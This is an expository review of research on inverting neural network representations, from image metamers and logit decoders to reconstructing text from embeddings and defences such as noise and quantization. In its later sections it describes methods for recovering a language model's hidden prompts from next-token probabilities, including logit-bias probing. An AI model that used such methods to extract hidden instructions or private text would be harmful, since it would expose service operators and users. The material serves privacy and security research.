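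Aliasing occurs when a layer skips positions without first smoothing its input. If a layer keeps every second value of the striped row 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, it gets 10, 10, 10, the same as for a row of all 10s. Fine stripes and a uniform patch then match, though a person can easily tell them apart. If the layer first averages each pair of neighbours, the stripes give 5, 5, 5 and the uniform row still gives 10, 10, 10. Feather and colleagues built this kind of smoothing into a version of AlexNet.

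The smoothed AlexNet resisted adversarial examples about as well as another version whose first stage imitated the visual cortex, but its metamers were much easier to recognise. Resistance to attack therefore doesn't fully explain recognisability. Across 26 image networks, resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. The example with the ears can explain why adversarial training helps at all, but it also suggests that more resistant networks should have more recognisable metamers, and the evidence for that is weak.

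Adversarial training doesn't make a network human-like in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks made different errors from people, and others suggesting that these networks may not use human-like features.

### Pictures from the logits of two kinds of classifier

The results of Engstrom and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training makes a network keep more information about an image or only makes its gradients more useful to a search. A trained decoder doesn't use those gradients, so Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained decoders on the logits of an ordinary 152-layer ResNet and an adversarially trained one in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*.

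Their decoder G turns the 1,000 logits z and 120 random numbers into a picture 64 pixels wide. It learns by trying to fool a discriminator that scores a picture x as

D(x, z) = (w + Wz)ᵀ Ψ(x),

where Ψ is a network that extracts features from the picture, and w and W are learned weights. The part with w judges whether the picture looks real, and the part with W judges whether it fits the logits. There is no separate penalty for wrong pixels, unlike in Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder.

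The pictures, including those from the ordinary network, preserved colours, textures and general backgrounds, and at a glance showed much the same scene as the photograph. They did not preserve exact positions, the number of objects or whether the scene faced left or right. Four people then compared pairs of reconstructions of 64 photographs and chose the one in each pair that was closer to the original.

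| Comparison | Choices |
|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet against ordinary ResNet | 76.5% to 23.5% |
| New decoder against the 2016 method, same adversarially trained ResNet | 87.5% to 12.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet against Inception, another ordinary network | 52.7% to 47.3% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks keep more information in their logits than ordinary networks do. Their result shows that the advantage extends beyond gradient searches. But ordinary networks' logits could hold just as much information in a form that is harder to decode, as may have happened with AlexNet and the autoencoders in 2015.

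Teterwak and colleagues' findings mostly agree with what Dosovitskiy and Brox found in AlexNet's logits in 2015. The blurry 2015 pictures had the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places, which is compatible with losing exact positions. Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions show recognisable objects and much more detail, and they attribute the weaker earlier results to weaker decoders, not missing information. Their comparison with the 2016 method supports this for one ResNet, since both decoders received the same logits. It didn't include AlexNet, so it doesn't establish how much detail AlexNet's logits held.

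Some of the new detail must come from the decoder. When Teterwak and colleagues ran reconstructions of correctly classified photographs through the classifiers, the adversarially trained network gave the original label in 54% of cases and the ordinary network did so in 49.3%. This test has more possible labels than the 16 categories used for metamers, but about half of the reconstructions failed it. Those reconstructions look like the photograph to a person but don't match it for the network, the reverse of a late-layer metamer.

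Changing the 120 random numbers while keeping the logits fixed produced small changes in shape, pose and position, and often a mirror image. This fits the networks' training, which used mirrored copies of the photographs. The pictures were never upside down, but the decoder could have learned this without the logits, since photographs of upside-down animals are rare, so it isn't good evidence that the logits record which way is up. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated the input photographs by 90 degrees, the reconstructed animals were badly distorted, although textures such as brushwood survived.

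Teterwak and colleagues found clearer evidence in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so training for classification does not encourage a network to use this shared amount. In the adversarially trained network, however, changing it altered the contrast and sharpness of the decoded picture. When they brightened photographs and measured the logits, the shared amount changed steadily with brightness. The logits of this network therefore contained some information about brightness that the class probabilities did not.

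### Different invariances or unnatural images

Unrecognisable metamers may mean that a network's invariances differ from ours, as Feather and colleagues argue. They may also simply mean that the search, with no prior to keep it among natural images, produced images unlike any the network was trained to respond to. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found unnatural matches like these in 2014.

The unrestricted search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same kind of search gives far more recognisable images from adversarially trained networks, and from the middle layers of networks with less aliasing. Feather and colleagues also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties when generating metamers from an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised more of these images than those made without the penalties, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained network without penalties.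 Because smoothness is only a weak description of natural images, a stronger prior might still close the gap.

There is also good evidence for the other explanation. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that networks often resemble people in their judgements of natural images and sounds. Many different functions can fit the same training data and agree on ordinary photographs while disagreeing about noise, so it isn't surprising that separately trained networks do too. Teterwak's decoder, which stays close to natural images, produced recognisable pictures from the logits of an ordinary network. Such a network can therefore yield unrecognisable metamers while retaining some of the information a person would need to recognise the scene.

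The two explanations are compatible if the claim about invariance covers all images, including those a camera would never produce. One unrecognisable match is then enough to show a difference from human vision, just as Jacobsen and colleagues showed excessive invariance by constructing an image of one object with the logits of an image of another. But such a match doesn't show that the network classifies ordinary photographs in a way people would find alien. Testing that would require comparing the natural images that match in the network with those that people treat as the same.

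The choice of search method can even reverse the conclusion. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) measured alignment using images from different inversion losses and got very different results. It recommends a loss with no regulariser for comparing models. This suits studies of what the network itself enforces, because a prior can add recognisable content that the features don't require. But it can't show how the network behaves on natural images, and leaving out the prior doesn't make the sample of matches representative. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, which studies metamers for models of early human vision, warns that any experiment uses only a small subset of the possible metamers, and that how they are generated can strongly affect the outcome. Feather and colleagues accept that uneven sampling could distort comparisons between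 networks, though it can't explain away the unrecognisable matches themselves.

Referees raised further objections in the reviews that NeurIPS published with the 2019 paper. One noted that some metamers' features had a correlation of only about 0.9 with the target features, so imperfect matching might explain part of the effect. The 2023 study found that closer matches were no easier to recognise, which largely answers this objection. Another referee suspected that a metamer generated for one person's brain might also be unrecognisable to other people, though nobody can yet run that experiment. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the invariances peculiar to one network, so a recognition system doesn't need so many of them.

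The same referee questioned comparing a network trained for one task with the whole of human perception. *MAME* (2025) describes brain scans in which Jagadeesh and Gardner found texture-like representations, similar to Gram matrices, in areas of the visual cortex that respond to objects. An image that matched a photograph only in those areas might have its parts in the wrong places, but a person could still notice this using other areas. Feather and colleagues similarly say that a network layer can fail their test even if the brain contains the same representation, because the brain may combine it with others. A network that copied its input would pass the test perfectly, so passing proves little too.

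In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. They then searched for images that match a photograph in several networks at once. The search cycled through the networks, taking ten steps towards a match in each. With four ordinary convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, it produced recognisable images from late layers without a prior. About 25 other networks gave late-layer images the expected label about 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the group's earlier experiments.

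This supports the finding that many invariances belong to a single network, because a pattern that matches for only one network no longer gives a good match overall. Four networks also supply more features than one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra constraints on the image. The number of networks can't be the only cause, since four ordinary vision transformers, a newer type of network without AlexNet's sliding kernels, did not produce recognisable late-layer images. Four adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues used networks and automatic image measures instead of human trials, so it is unknown how often people would name the objects correctly.

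## From images to text, 2020–2026

Most work on images used inversion to study networks, but researchers who applied it to text were mainly concerned with privacy. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a sentence or passage, and a search service can use it to find texts with similar meanings. Companies often store these vectors, but not the texts, in a database run by someone else. This protects the texts only if nobody can reconstruct them from the vectors.

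The same problem had come up with pictures. Weinzaepfel and colleagues inverted SIFT descriptors in 2011 to find out what a search service could learn from them. Face recognition systems store a template of features computed from a photograph of each person. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) mention Vec2Face, a 2020 method that reconstructed faces from such features. Other systems compute features on the user's device and share only those with a service provider. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) cite earlier findings that shared features can reveal sensitive attributes of the input, and warn against assuming that an embedding is safe because it is just a list of numbers.

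### Words have no gradient

Song and Raghunathan knew of both methods developed for images, but noted that text is discrete and sparse, while images are often treated as continuous and dense. A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the features match better, but it can only change a word by replacing it with another. Trying every possible text is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word sequences.

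They got around this by letting the search blend words. Language models begin by replacing each word w with a vector v_w, and the rest of the computation is continuous. For each position i in the text, the search adjusts a list of scores zᵢ, one for every word in the vocabulary, and gives the model the weighted average

v̂ᵢ = Σ_w softmax(zᵢ / T)_w × v_w.

At the end, it picks the word with the highest score at each position. The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two words have scores of 1.0 and 0.9, their weights are 52% and 48% when T is 1, but 88% and 12% when T is 0.05, the value used in the experiments.

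A blend can match the target without containing the right word. Suppose each word vector is a single number, with 1 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 3 for "dog", and the hidden word is "fox". An equal blend of "cat" and "dog" gives 2, which matches "fox" exactly. A low temperature makes such blends less likely, but it also makes the search more likely to get stuck on one word.

Song and Raghunathan tested the search on sentences from books, trying to recover the words but not their order. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of original words that the search found. A perfect score is 100. An LSTM is a network that reads a sentence word by word, and BERT and ALBERT are 12-layer language models.

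| Embedding model | Direct search | Search through word averages | Trained word predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.7 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 35.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| BERT | 0.9 | 49.7 | 59.8 |
| ALBERT | 3.1 | 62.3 | 74.3 |

The direct search almost completely failed on BERT and ALBERT, though for BERT it worked much better on lower-layer embeddings than on higher-layer ones. Song and Raghunathan suggest that the search may find synonyms or related words with similar embeddings, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi's search found pictures with too many flamingos.

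But BERT's embeddings did contain information about the words. For the middle column, Song and Raghunathan trained a linear map from the embedding to the average of the sentence's word vectors, then looked for a small set of words whose vectors had that average. For the last column, they trained a network to predict the words directly from the embedding, which doesn't require access to the embedding model's weights. Both methods recovered about half or more of the words from BERT's embeddings. Similarly, a trained decoder had recovered colours from AlexNet's logits that the search had missed.

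### Recovering whole sentences

A set of words can be correct and still leave the meaning open. "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" contain the same three words, as Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to write out the sentence in order. GPT-2 normally predicts each word from the ones before it, and they gave it the embedding in place of an initial word. If e is the embedding and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words, training minimises

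−Σ log p(wᵢ | e, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Nash and colleagues had trained their image sampler in the same way, with pixels instead of words.

Li and colleagues tested five embedding models and counted how many named entities, such as people and places, appeared in the reconstructions. Their decoder recovered about 40% of the names in a set of casual conversations and 15% in sentences from Wikipedia. Song and Raghunathan's word predictors recovered less than 3% in every case. Most of the words the predictors got right were common ones such as "a", "to" and "you", so their F1 scores had overstated the danger.

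A language model can write a plausible sentence without an embedding, so Li and colleagues also measured how many of the original words it could guess that way. They trained another GPT-2 on the same conversations and gave it the first word of each sentence and everything said earlier. It recovered about 23% of the original words, compared with 60% to 72% for the decoders that received embeddings. Most of the recovered content must therefore have come from the embeddings.

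Specific details were harder to recover. When the hidden sentence was a question about the population of Fresno, seven out of ten reconstructions did not name the city. Most of them were still questions about population, something like "What was the population of the city in 2010?"

### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues went further and tried to recover the exact text. Their introduction cites both Mahendran and Vedaldi and Dosovitskiy and Brox, and their method, vec2text, combines the two approaches. They assume that an attacker has obtained an embedding e and can use the embedding model φ to embed other texts, but can't see its weights or compute its gradients. The goal is to find the text x that maximises the cosine similarity

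cos(φ(x), e) = φ(x) · e / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖e‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The method begins with a trained decoder that generates a first guess at the text from its embedding. Morris and colleagues built the decoder from T5, a pretrained language model that turns one text into another. Because T5 takes text as input, a small network converts the embedding into 16 vectors that take the place of words.

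A second model, the corrector, then edits the guess. Vec2text embeds the current guess x⁽ᵗ⁾ and gives the corrector four inputs: the target embedding e, the embedding of the guess φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾), the difference e − φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾) and the guess itself. The corrector writes a new guess, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times. In training, the corrector learns only to turn first guesses into the original texts, but it can make many corrections in a row because those first guesses ranged from poor to nearly right.

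Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. In the first guess, he was born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and the guess's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original's. The second version had the right year but the wrong day and a town called "Egeland". The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

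The first guess resembles the output of Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder because it comes from a single pass through a network trained on pairs of embeddings and texts. The corrections resemble Mahendran and Vedaldi's search because each one is meant to bring the candidate's features closer to the target. The corrector has learned from examples how to change the words for a given difference between two embeddings, whereas the earlier search follows a gradient.

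A text decoder can't show uncertainty as blur, as an image decoder can. It has to write either "Erlangen" or "Ebingen", so a wrong town looks as definite as a right one. The same was true of guessed edges in Dosovitskiy and Brox's sharper pictures of 2016.

### Exact matches

The search is harder with text because text is discrete, but success is easier to define because a reconstructed sentence either matches the original exactly or doesn't. A reconstructed photograph almost never matches the original pixel for pixel, so researchers have to decide how similar the two must be to count as a success.

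Morris and colleagues tested GTR-base, an open embedding model, on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). They also tested OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on web passages, with separate models for texts of up to 32 and up to 128 tokens. The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
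|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, up to 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, up to 128 tokens (average 81) | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at each step instead of one. If it keeps eight, the corrector generates eight new versions of each, and vec2text keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. This helps when the corrector's top-ranked edit is bad.

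The longer texts were much harder to recover exactly, but the reconstructions contained most of the right tokens, with an F1 score of 84. Exact recovery is a strict test for a long text, because one wrong token out of 81 counts as a failure. If each token were independently right 97% of the time, a 32-token text would be exact 38% of the time and an 81-token text 8% of the time.

The high success rate on short texts is less surprising given how few bits they require. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token needs about 15 bits, so a 32-token text needs at most 480. GTR-base produces 768 numbers, which occupy 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision. The embedding has more than enough room for the text, unlike AlexNet's logits for an image. This doesn't guarantee that the embedding stores the exact words, since its training only encourages related texts to have similar embeddings.

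Re-embedding the guesses was essential. In a separate test without beam search, vec2text recovered 52.0% of texts after 50 corrections, while a corrector that was not given the embedding of its own guess recovered only 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered, although Linden and Kindermann had found in 1989 that the result of a search depended on its starting point. Vec2text recovered 50.0% of texts after 20 corrections when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from the trained decoder's guess.

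### Collisions and invented names

An attacker doesn't have the original text, so they can only check a reconstruction by comparing its embedding with the original's. Morris and colleagues assume that if the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the text is right. A match this close would be much weaker evidence for an image, because many different images can have nearly the same logits.

The check works for text only if different texts rarely have the same embedding. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed texts with similar embeddings but no words in common. In their own experiments, they found very few reconstructions with a high similarity and the wrong words. They suggest that such collisions may not exist for these embedding models, or that vec2text may have learned to avoid them. If it learned to avoid them, the language model would be acting as a prior, much as a smoothness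 penalty keeps an image search away from unnatural patterns. (Later work on whether language models are injective, meaning that different inputs never share the same features, concerns exact collisions.) Even a similarity close to 1 doesn't show that a text has been recovered, since the average rounded to 0.99 both when vec2text recovered 40% of the texts and when it recovered 92%.

Names are a good test of how much of the recovered text comes from the prior. Morris and colleagues used clinical notes from a hospital database in which other researchers had put invented names where the patients' names had been removed. A language model might guess a common medical phrase from context, but it has little chance of guessing an invented surname. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names from 32-token excerpts, compared with 11% in its first guess, although it recovered only 26% of the excerpts exactly.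 Specialised terms such as "hypoxic" were the hardest to recover.

Vec2text also worked on kinds of text that it hadn't trained on, especially when the text was short. It exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged about 16 tokens. On news and scientific text with about 125 tokens per example, it got roughly 50% to 65% of the tokens right and predicted frequent words better than rare ones.

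### Adding noise to the embeddings

Morris and colleagues tried a simple defence, which adds random noise to each number in an embedding:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε,

where each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The noise should be strong enough to stop vec2text but weak enough for the embedding to remain useful for search. The main text of the paper gives the wrong noise level for one of the results, so the figures below come from its appendix. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts have in common, on a scale from 0 to 100.

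| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The main text reports that a noise level of 0.1 preserves search quality and reduces BLEU by 10%. The appendix shows that this result is for a level of 0.001, and that a level of 0.1 makes the embeddings useless for search. The best compromise is 0.01, which reduces search quality by 2% and BLEU by 87%.

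Even at these low levels, the noise adds up because it affects all 768 numbers. Its total length is about λ√768, or 0.28 when λ is 0.01, which is more than a quarter of the embedding's length if that length is 1. Search can still work because it only has to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones, which usually have quite different embeddings. Exact recovery is more sensitive to noise because it requires distinguishing texts that differ by as little as a comma.

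Still, the test probably overstates the protection. Vec2text had been trained only on embeddings without noise, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train it on noisy ones. They also warn that someone might infer general facts even from a noisy embedding, such as the area of medicine a note concerns.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) retested the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94.0% of the GTR-base texts exactly, compared with the original 92.0%, and 8.1% of the longer ada-002 texts, compared with 8.0%. This confirms that the released models perform as reported, but not that training new ones would give the same results.

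Because Morris and colleagues hadn't released their model for short ada-002 texts, Seputis and colleagues couldn't check its figure of 60.9%. They instead used the 128-token model on 32-token texts, and it recovered only 4.8%. Both released models worked best on texts about as long as the ones they had trained on. An attacker who doesn't know the length of a text may therefore do much worse than the headline figures, or may need several models.

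Results on unfamiliar kinds of text were less consistent. The BLEU score for Quora questions was 95.1, close to the original paper's 95.5, but the score for a set of tweets fell from 80.7 to 57.7. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used versions of the model that had more training, and note that some of the original tests included as few as 90 texts.

Seputis and colleagues also tried to recover leaked passwords, which have little grammar or meaning for a language model to use. The ada-002 model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. An easy password was often a name followed by two digits, so the prior may have helped a little, but it can't supply the right digits. The GTR-base model recovered none. It was trained on less data, all of it from Wikipedia passages, but the researchers don't know whether this is the reason.

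Seputis and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores each number in an embedding less precisely, as an alternative to noise. With 8 bits per number, search quality barely changed on any of five datasets, while BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one of them and from 35.9 to 27.3 on another. Quantization also avoids the need to choose a noise level. But they didn't train a new vec2text model on quantized embeddings, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in BLEU comes from lost information and how much from unfamiliar inputs.

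### Newer commercial embeddings

Ada-002 is no longer typical of commercial embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. They tested each on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters from each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

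| Kind of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These figures are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base, the same embedding model that Morris and colleagues tested, also scored much lower here. Elaasar and Lopes used a weaker search, with at most five corrections and no beam search. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and the sensitivity to length that Seputis and colleagues found may have lowered the scores on the short test texts.

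The newer commercial models were easier to invert than GTR-base in every category. Their embeddings are also longer (1,536 numbers for OpenAI's model and 1,024 for Mistral's), but the models differ in other ways too, so Elaasar and Lopes don't attribute the result to length.

The high figure for health-related instructions needs some caution. The instructions were questions and requests containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not medical records, and many followed a standard pattern. A decoder that has recovered the name of a disease and the general topic may be able to guess the rest. Rewording the general instructions reduced exact matches for all three models, which would also fit a decoder biased toward familiar phrases.

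Elaasar and Lopes didn't run vec2text without an embedding or with a different text's embedding, so they can't separate the prior's contribution from the embedding's. Such a control would resemble the wrong-trial test for brain scans. Li and colleagues' test of GPT-2 without embeddings is the closest equivalent for text.

A reconstruction can also be nearly right and still change the meaning. In one of Elaasar and Lopes's examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment. They scored similarity of meaning with an automatic measure, and every category of ordinary prose averaged more than 87 out of 100. They point out that these scores don't show whether names, numbers or other sensitive details survived.

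### Prompts from next-token probabilities

A language model's output can also reveal its input. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Morris, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover the prompt from these probabilities in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). Companies often add hidden instructions to a user's message, and anyone who could recover the prompt could read them.

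Their decoder, again built from T5, received the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities from Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from the basic version and 23% from the version trained for chat. A decoder that saw only the text written by the chat version recovered none exactly. The best hand-written request for the prompt did better on the basic version, extracting 36.5% of prompts, but such requests never worked on the chat version.

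Morris and colleagues cite Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that an image classifier's probabilities retain a surprising amount of detail, and argue that the same might be true of language models. In both cases, much of the information is in very small probabilities. AlexNet's small class scores held most of what the decoder could recover of the picture, and prompt recovery was poor until the decoder received almost all of the 32,000 probabilities. However, the largest probabilities mattered more for the language model than for AlexNet, and keeping only the smallest was hardly better than keeping a random selection. Morris and colleagues also found that prompts were about equally easy to recover from small and large versions of GPT-2, which they contrast with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that images became harder to recover after more layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because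 Dosovitskiy and Brox compared layers within one network, while Morris and colleagues compared the final outputs of different networks.

The prior can fill in missing details here too. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. In the reconstruction, the question was whether *The Catcher in the Rye* had won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951. The structure of the question was right, but the book was wrong, and 1951 is the year that book came out. The decoder's general knowledge had made the wrong details consistent with each other, so a reader couldn't have detected the mistake by checking the facts.

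Hiding the probabilities isn't enough to prevent the attack. Many services let users add a bias to the score of a chosen token and will return the most likely token. Suppose the most likely token has a log-probability of −1 and another has −7. The service returns the second token once its bias exceeds 6, so a user can find this gap by trying different biases. Repeating this for each token recovers the whole distribution, although it takes a great many requests.

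Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of these requests are unnecessary. The model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state h, a vector of D numbers, by a fixed matrix with one row w_i for each token. The difference between two log-probabilities is therefore

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h,

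because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit. D independent differences are enough to determine h, and with it the whole distribution. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 values would replace 100,277. This also changes how one should count the information in the output, since 32,000 probabilities contain no more than the much shorter hidden state.

The saving allowed them to use the probabilities from many successive tokens of the model's reply, not just the first. Some parts of a prompt may affect the output only later in the reply. With 64 tokens, they recovered 51% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier result from probabilities. On a separate set of requests for computer code, their method recovered about 60%, compared with 17% for the best previous method. A decoder trained on 16 tokens of each reply also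 improved when given 32 in testing. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, with 33% of prompts recovered exactly from 32 tokens. Nazir and colleagues suggest that its more extensive training for safety and instruction-following may be the reason, but they haven't tested this.

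## What recovering an input shows about a representation

Recovering an input image from a network's features with a decoder is evidence that the features contain the image's details, though even that conclusion needs some care. The reconstruction does not by itself show that the network represents those details or uses them to reach its answer.

Teterwak and colleagues found that a decoder can recover a photograph's brightness from the amount that all the logits share. The class probabilities don't depend on that amount, so recovering a property from the logits doesn't show that the network uses it to classify the image.

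A recovered detail may have come from a prior rather than from the representation, although a test like the one with the blue apple can guard against this. A failure to recover a detail is harder to interpret. Song and Raghunathan's trained predictor used the same BERT embeddings as their direct search but found many of the words that the search had missed, so what the embeddings seemed to contain depended on the method.

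### Information that a given decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this dependence into the definition of information. In its example, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but someone who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing about the plans.

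Their definition starts from a family V of allowed decoders. Let φ be the features and y the detail to predict. Each decoder f gives a probability to every possible value of y, and

H_V(y | φ) = the lowest average of −log f(y | φ) that any decoder in V achieves.

H_V(y) is the same quantity for decoders that don't see the features. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(φ → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | φ).

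If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower.

Suppose the features are two random bits, a and b, and the detail is whether they differ. The two bits determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a decoder that can only turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability does no better than guessing, because neither bit alone is informative about the answer. The usable information for this family of decoders is therefore zero. If another layer also computes the product ab, the same kind of decoder can use the sum a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. It can then get the answer right every time, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

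The new layer received only a and b, so it can't have increased the mutual information. Xu and colleagues argue that this is why mutual information describes learning poorly. The layers of an image classifier can't increase the mutual information with the label, yet they make the label much easier to predict.

The definition also gives another way to read Dosovitskiy and Brox's errors. For decoders that predict an average with a fixed spread around it, usable information is the reduction in squared error compared with always giving the same best guess. Always returning the average photograph would give an error of about 71%, or 0.50 when squared. At FC6, the 2015 decoder had an error of 51% (0.26 when squared) and the larger 2016 decoder 46% (0.21). By this rough calculation, the first removed 48% of the squared error and the second 58%, though both used the same layer of the same network.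 Each figure measures how much of the image that decoder could use, not how much FC6 contains.

Subtracting from H_V(y) removes whatever the decoder could have guessed without the features. Li and colleagues similarly tested how many words GPT-2 could guess without the embedding. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what the features add beyond some other variable. Conditioning on a photograph's class, for example, would exclude details typical of that class.

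The definition does not specify which family V to use, and the right choice depends on the question. When the question is about privacy, V should contain whatever an attacker could build. When it is about what a network can do with its own features, V should contain only what the network's later layers can compute, which may be far less.

### Language models that keep every prompt distinct

A recent proof makes the choice of decoder even more important. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed that decoder-only transformer language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different features. The theorem concerns the features at the last position, which is the only one that reflects the whole prompt, because the features at each position depend only on that token and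 the ones before it.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the feature 2w for one prompt and w² for another. The two features are equal only if w is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. A real transformer has far more weights, but its components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For any pair of prompts, this means that either the features coincide for every setting of the weights, or the settings where they coincide have zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing a setting that gives the two prompts different features. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the settings where any two prompts share the same features still have zero volume in total.

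The proof shows that training almost surely doesn't move the weights into one of these exceptions, because a step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights but doesn't flatten any region of it to zero volume.

The argument depends on smoothness, because ReLU would turn the two features into max(0, w) and max(0, 2w), which are equal for every negative weight. The proof therefore doesn't apply to AlexNet, which uses ReLU, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers to later work. The proof also covers only inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that if a search may use arbitrary inputs to match a language model's outputs, the result need not resemble the original. The same freedom produced unrecognisable metamers in vision.

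Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They compared 100,000 prompts with each other, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any pair was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the final layer.

The theorem treats weights and features as real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. Suppose the features are 4,096 numbers stored with 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A prompt of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can require about 170,000 bits, so some prompts of that length must share the same stored features. Comparing samples of ordinary text would probably not uncover such a pair.

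von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how close models come to collisions in practice. He found none at full precision or when he rounded the features to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also measured the distance between two prompts' features for each token in which the prompts differ. For the hardest pairs, this distance shrank as the prompts got longer. It plays the same role as the constant A that Bruna and colleagues used to measure the stability of an inverse.

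### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their result into an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers a prompt exactly, one token at a time. It needs the features at every position, not only the last. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The features at the first position depend only on the first token, so SipIt tries each candidate until one reproduces them, and finds a. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" for the second position, and "ab" matches.

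SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2's features, including prompts made of random tokens. Each prompt was 20 tokens long. Recovery took 28 seconds on average when SipIt used gradients to choose which candidates to try, and 3,890 seconds when it tried them in random order. The method tolerates errors in the features smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

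Because SipIt has access to every position, it needs at most about a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Trying all prompts of that length against the last position alone would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. The theorem guarantees that the last position identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that position to future work. In Xu's terms, the last position has all the information, but no one has shown how much of it a practical decoder can use.

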